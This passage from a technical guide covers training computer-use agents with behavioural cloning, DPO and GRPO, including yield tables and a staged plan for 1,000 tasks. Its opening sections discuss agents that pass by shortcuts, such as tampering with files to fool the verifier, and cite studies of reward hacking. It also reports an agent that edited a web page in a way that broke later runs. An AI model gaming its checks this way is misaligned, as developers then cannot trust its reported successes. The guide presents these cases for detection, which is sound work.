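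But GRPO's scaling can cancel a partial penalty. If a shortcut gets a reward of 0.25 and the other seven runs fail, dividing by the standard deviation gives the shortcut an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had received the full reward. If one of the other runs passes without a shortcut, that run gets an advantage of +2.56 and the shortcut's falls to +0.28. The penalties may have worked well partly because the models could solve many of the puzzles.

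When a group contains one shortcut and seven failures, giving the shortcut a reward of 0 produces no training signal. A reward of −1 gives the shortcut an advantage of −2.65 but gives each failure +0.38, so training mildly reinforces whatever the failed runs did. On such tasks, it may be better to give the shortcut a 0 and wait until the agent can succeed without a shortcut.

Penalties also depend on detecting the shortcut. In the puzzles, comparing the files before and after each attempt caught all tampering. Desktop shortcuts leave less consistent evidence, and if the detector misses one type, training may favour it over the types the detector catches.

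### The gap between training and held-out verifiers

A developer can detect shortcuts early by keeping a second verifier out of training. The developer regularly runs it on a sample of tasks and plots its pass rate beside the training verifier's. In the first example, the training verifier's pass rate rises from 12% to 96% over three rounds, while an accurate held-out verifier's pass rate falls from 9.8% to 0.5%.

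Published training runs include milder versions of this pattern. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that answered questions about charts and was rewarded only for the format of its answers. Its reward rose 4.7-fold, while its accuracy rose 1.1-fold. In two other studies cited by Gupta and Joshi, reward diverged from true performance only after about 250 and 450 training steps, so a single check early in training would have missed the problem.

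The two verifiers will usually disagree somewhat from the start, because both make ordinary errors. A change in the amount of disagreement is therefore more informative than the amount itself. If each sample contains 200 runs that passed the training verifier, and the share rejected by the held-out verifier rises from 10% to 17%, the increase is about twice its standard error. That justifies stopping to read the rejected runs, but it doesn't prove that the agent has learned a shortcut, because the agent may have found a valid method that the held-out verifier doesn't recognise.

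A stable gap doesn't rule out shortcuts either, since both verifiers may accept the same one. Repeatedly choosing the checkpoint with the best held-out score also makes that verifier part of the selection process. A small set of human-reviewed tasks, used only occasionally, provides a check on both.

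## Choosing a method and an order of training

Once a developer trusts the pass-or-fail marks in a log, the choice of method depends mainly on how the passes are spread across the tasks. It also depends on which model produced the runs, what the log recorded about them, and whether the developer can run the tasks again.

### What eight runs per task yield

If an agent passes a task with probability p, eight independent runs contain, on average, 8p passes and 8 × 7 × p(1 − p) pass–fail pairs. The group is mixed unless all eight runs pass or all eight fail, so it is mixed with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

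| Pass rate | Expected passes | Expected pairs | Chance of a mixed group | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.16 | 1.1 | 15% | Check the script, then look for passes elsewhere |
| 10% | 0.8 | 5.0 | 57% | Clone every confirmed pass, and build step pairs |
| 50% | 4 | 14 | 99% | Use any of the methods; DPO and GRPO gain most here |
| 90% | 7.2 | 5.0 | 57% | Cap the passes, and study the few failures |

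At a 2% pass rate, about 85% of tasks have no pairs and the rest have about seven each, usually all using the same passed run, so the average of 1.1 pairs per task is misleading.

The rows for 10% and 90% have the same numbers of pairs and mixed groups, but verifier errors affect them differently. With the error rates used earlier (5% false positives and 10% false negatives), a third of the passes are really failures when the true success rate is 10%, and 73% are when it is 2%. When the true success rate is 90%, almost half of the recorded failures are really successes. The runs most worth checking by hand are therefore passes on hard tasks and failures on easy ones.

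### A decision procedure

1. Count the passes for each task separately. If every task has a pass rate of 25%, about 90% of groups of eight are mixed. If a quarter of the tasks always pass and the others never do, the average is the same, but DPO and GRPO have nothing to compare.

2. Count the runs per task. One run per task leaves cloning, KTO, or pairs built from alternative actions at single steps. At a 50% pass rate, two runs form a mixed group half the time, four runs 88% of the time and eight runs 99%.

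3. Find out which policy made the runs. If it was the model about to be trained, both passes and failures are useful. If it was a stronger model, clone its passes but be wary of its failures, since the student may never make those mistakes. *CoTrace* (2026), a paper on terminal agents, summarises earlier research as favouring on-policy samples for preference training.

4. Look for stored log-probabilities. Cloning and DPO don't need them. If they are missing and the developer can't recompute them, use the logged failures in step-level DPO and keep GRPO for fresh runs.

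5. Test whether the environment resets completely. If it doesn't, stop after cloning and DPO. If it does, online GRPO is an option for tasks with mixed groups. Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, describe an agent that edited its home page to add a direct link to an order form. The change outlasted the session, and later agents failed because of it.

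### Tasks that never pass

Eight failures in a row are weak evidence that the agent cannot do a task. An agent with a true pass rate of 31% would still fail eight times in a row about 5% of the time. The developer should first check the script and the starting state. If both are sound, more attempts may be enough to get a pass.

Otherwise, the passes have to come from somewhere else. Lai and colleagues sampled runs from several commercial models and sorted the tasks into fully solved, partly solved and unsolved. For the partly solved tasks, they trained their own model on the initial passes and used it to sample more. For the unsolved tasks, they picked a model at random from a strong pool for each action, so one run could combine the skills of several models.

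Other systems build on partial progress. *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes a separate branch for valid tasks that ordinary collection leaves unsolved. This branch keeps procedures that worked for use in later attempts, and saves the machine's state at verified milestones so that new attempts can continue from there. In *CUA-Master*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) return the machine to a snapshot after a local failure and retry with feedback, which preserves the sound first part of the run.

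Passing runs obtained in these ways are better suited to cloning than to GRPO, because the agent would rarely produce them on its own. A run assembled from several models also has no single set of log-probabilities for computing GRPO's importance ratios.

More reinforcement learning is unlikely to solve these tasks without such help. Vattikonda and colleagues' agents never solved 14 of the 33 kinds of office task in WorkArena, with or without reinforcement learning. The developer should set such tasks aside and try them again with the next version of the model, but keep a small share of tasks that are impossible by design, since these teach the agent to declare failure.

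### Why cloning usually comes first

A common order is cloning, then step-level preference training, then online reinforcement learning. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* explains a similar order by how much feedback each stage provides. Cloning gives feedback on every token, step-level training on every response, and online training only on the whole run. Each stage therefore starts from a model that can already produce valid responses. The report's middle stage uses reinforcement learning on single responses instead of DPO, but like DPO it corrects local errors, such as invalid actions, without running the device.

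The yield table shows another reason to clone before using GRPO. If cloning raises a task's pass rate from 2% to 10%, the chance of a mixed group rises from 15% to 57%, so the same number of live runs produces almost four times as many groups that GRPO can use.

DPO fits between cloning and GRPO because it also learns from failed runs, which filtered cloning discards. Xue and colleagues describe an agent's own successes as clean but not very informative, and its failures as noisy but full of information about what it can't yet do. It also makes sense to use the failures before online training, while they still resemble the agent's current mistakes, because they may no longer do so after hundreds of online updates.

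The DPO stage is optional. *Qwen-CUA* and NorthCUA both go straight from supervised training to online reinforcement learning, where fresh failures are plentiful. DPO is probably most useful to a developer with a large log and few desktops.

### How much cloning to do

Xue and colleagues recommend light initial training. EvoCUA's used about 1,000 high-quality runs, enough to teach the set of actions and the format of the reasoning. They found that heavier initial training gave better supervised scores but made the model harder to improve later. For the later rounds, they insist on the strictly on-policy data discussed earlier. They base this advice on more than a thousand experiments but don't publish a direct comparison of light and heavy initial training.

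Lai and colleagues made a similar choice. They ran behavioural cloning for three epochs (passes through the data) but started reinforcement learning from the checkpoint after the first epoch, because its behaviour was more varied.

Vattikonda and colleagues measured the trade-off directly. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced demonstrations, and an 8-billion-parameter student cloned the successful ones. At regular points during cloning, they branched off a copy of the student and trained it with GRPO on its own fresh runs. They tried 1,370 combinations of settings in all. The table gives success rates on new versions of the training tasks and on tasks absent from training:

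| Student | MiniWoB++, new versions / new tasks | WorkArena, new versions / new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.5% / 36.4% | 8.3% / 4.2% |
| GRPO only | 43.5% / 43.5% | 8.0% / 11.5% |
| Cloning only | 55.2% / 56.7% | 28.4% / 26.4% |
| Cloning, then GRPO | 67.2% / 63.3% | 35.4% / 28.8% |

Switching from cloning early, but not at the very start, worked best. On new MiniWoB++ tasks, the combination matched the best result from cloning alone with about 6 exaFLOPs of compute instead of 11 (an exaFLOP is a billion billion operations). Demonstrations took a lot of compute because the teacher was large and its failed attempts also counted towards the total.

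GRPO alone did not improve performance on new versions of the WorkArena tasks, which is expected when the student starts at 8% and most groups contain no passes. On entirely new WorkArena tasks, adding GRPO to cloning raised the score by only 2.4 points, and each score has a standard error of 2.0.

The second stage can use behavioural cloning instead of GRPO. Vattikonda and colleagues trained a Qwen student to imitate its own fresh passing runs because this was more stable than GRPO, and its score on new versions of the MiniWoB++ tasks rose from 57.0% to 65.0%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from fresh runs rather than the particular objective, as in the experiments that varied the age of DPO's data.

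These agents read web pages as text and needed at most about ten steps per task. The best switching point for a desktop agent could be quite different, especially since the calculation leaves out the cost of running the machines. NorthCUA's training, for example, starts with more than four million interaction steps. A large first stage may do less harm if the data is varied.

### Moving online, and going back to cloning

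Huang and colleagues switched EvoCUA to online training because stored runs can't show how the screen would respond to new actions. EvoCUA-1.5 also filters its training tasks by the current policy's pass rate.

When it came out in July 2026, it scored 63.2% on OSWorld-Verified, higher than open models of similar size. The gain over EvoCUA-32B is slightly less than the seven points needed for significance if the two scores are treated as independent. Newer systems have scored much higher. Yu and colleagues reached 80.2% in November with a 27-billion-parameter model, and *Qwen-CUA* reports 86.2% with 397 billion parameters. Both used different data, and Qwen-CUA used far more of it, so these scores don't isolate the effect of online training.

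Online training can also stall, as it did in ComputerRL after 180 updates. Relaxing GRPO's clipping limit kept the agent's actions more varied but slowed learning. A round of cloning on about 130,000 steps from earlier successful runs restored variety without new desktop runs, and GRPO then continued up to update 360.

This alternation raised the overall score by 3.8 points, mainly by improving results on workflows across several applications, where the score rose from 16.1% to 27.2%. Scores on office tasks hardly changed (46.1% and 46.2%). Variety may matter most when a task has many possible routes and the agent has found few that work.

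### The case for staying with supervised data

Supervised training on a fixed log is easier to repeat and audit, and it can also use a stronger teacher, as Awadallah and colleagues did for Fara-1.5.

Online training may also add little once the supervised data is good. In *Qwen-CUA*'s final run, reinforcement learning raised the score on held-out tasks from 0.734 to a peak of 0.770. That took 800 updates and a system with access to almost 100,000 virtual processors. A smaller developer might gain more by spending the same money on better demonstrations. Qwen's developers also improve their demonstrations between iterations, using updated teacher models to redo those for instructions that the current model can't solve.

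They also start every supervised run from the same early checkpoint instead of the previous agent, which removes any harm from earlier rounds of training but keeps the improved data. This is a sensible default for repeated cloning.

The argument is weaker without a better teacher. Yu and colleagues argue that an agent learning only from its own runs stays limited to what it can already do and improves less each time. They add new tasks from instructional videos, an approach that is neither pure self-imitation nor online reinforcement learning. A teacher can also limit the student. In Vattikonda and colleagues' MiniWoB++ experiment, the Llama student trained by cloning stayed below its teacher's 63.2%, while the student with GRPO reached 67.2%.

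### What each method costs

A second copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, and a second copy of a model the size of Qwen-CUA takes almost 800 gigabytes. DPO can avoid keeping this copy loaded, because the developer can compute the reference probabilities of all stored responses once, before training. Online GRPO with a KL penalty can't do this, because the model generates new responses during training. Vattikonda and colleagues dropped the penalty after early tests showed that it slowed training without improving results.

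Live desktops usually cost more. In ARPO, Lu and colleagues made eight runs on each of 128 tasks per epoch, or 1,024 runs:

| Desktops running at once | Time per batch | Time per epoch | Desktop time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 minutes | 6.4 hours | 3 minutes |
| 256 | 19 minutes | 1.3 hours | 19 minutes |

Using 32 times as many desktops made collection only five times faster, probably because the desktops were waiting for the model. Over ARPO's 15 epochs, collection would take about 19 hours instead of 96, but use six times as much desktop time. A developer who rents desktops by the minute should add desktops only until the model server is busy. These runs stopped at 15 steps, so longer tasks would take more time.

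Model judges add a further cost. Slinko and colleagues paid about 13 cents per run to label the steps of failed coding runs. *PRO-CUA* samples new actions on stored screens, which saves desktop time during the update but requires many more judgements. With eight proposed actions per step, 8,000 runs of 30 steps would require 1.92 million judgements, so a small judge running on the developer's own hardware is almost essential.

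Online training can be small in scale if the job is narrow. NVIDIA (2026) published a tutorial that uses GRPO to train a model on one support-desk workflow in a test web application. Success on 20 held-out tasks rose from 50% to 85%, with seven tasks gained and none lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, all seven changes would go the same way less than 2% of the time. Counting gains and losses separately is good practice, but NVIDIA sells the hardware and publishes the software, and the test covers only one form.

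### A plan for 1,000 tasks

Suppose a log contains eight runs on each of 1,000 tasks, all from the model that the developer wants to train. The developer holds out 200 tasks, chosen so that easy and hard tasks appear in the same proportions, and trains on the other 800. With an invented mix of pass rates, and marks that are correct, the training tasks would yield roughly:

| Pass rate | Tasks | Passed runs | Passed runs, at most two per task | Mixed groups | Tasks with no pass |
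|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 320 | 51 | 51 | 48 | 272 |
| 10% | 240 | 192 | 182 | 137 | 103 |
| 50% | 160 | 640 | 314 | 159 | 1 |
| 90% | 80 | 576 | 160 | 46 | 0 |
| All | 800 | 1,459 | 706 | 389 | 376 |

(Rounding makes some columns differ slightly from their totals.)

The developer can then proceed in this order:

1. Measure the noise. With eight runs on each of the 200 held-out tasks, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a gain of less than two points may be chance. With one run per task, the threshold would be about six points. Each full evaluation takes 1,600 live runs, or about two hours at ARPO's speed with 256 desktops. Even offline training needs desktops for this.

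2. Audit the riskiest marks. About 141 training tasks have exactly one pass, and a person can review all of those runs. The developer should also test the scripts for a sample of the 376 tasks with no pass.

3. Clone the 706 capped runs, with redundant steps masked. At 30 steps each, they supply about 21,000 examples. The cap cuts the share of runs from the easiest tasks from 39% to 23%. Evaluate after each epoch, and stop when an epoch adds less than two points. Keep the earlier checkpoint in that case, because it is likely to have more varied behaviour.

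4. Build step-level DPO pairs from the 389 mixed groups, with at most three failed runs per task. This gives about 1,070 failures, each of which can supply one or two pairs. Train for one epoch. Stop early if the preferred responses keep losing probability, and discard the stage if it adds less than two points on the held-out tasks.

5. If desktops are available, run the new model eight times on every training task. This takes 6,400 runs, or about eight hours at ARPO's speed. Keep the tasks with between one and seven passes for GRPO, as Qwen's developers do. Even if training had changed nothing, these extra attempts would produce a first pass on about 100 of the 376 tasks that had none.

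6. Train with GRPO on the selected tasks, and evaluate after every second epoch. Some of those tasks will have passed only by luck. At the pass rates in the table, about 69% of their next groups would be mixed, compared with 49% without selection. If the share falls below half, repeat the trial runs and choose again.

The developer should end GRPO when three evaluations in a row fail to beat the best held-out score by two points, and return to the best checkpoint. *Qwen-CUA* kept the checkpoint from update 800 because the held-out score had fallen to 0.762 by update 1,000. A widening gap between the scores from the training verifier and a held-out verifier is a reason to stop at once, whatever the pass rate.

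If progress has stalled and the agent's actions have become repetitive, one round of cloning on a varied set of its recent passing runs may make a second round of GRPO worthwhile. If the second GRPO round also adds less than two points, the remaining budget is better spent on new tasks, or on demonstrations for the tasks the agent still never passes.
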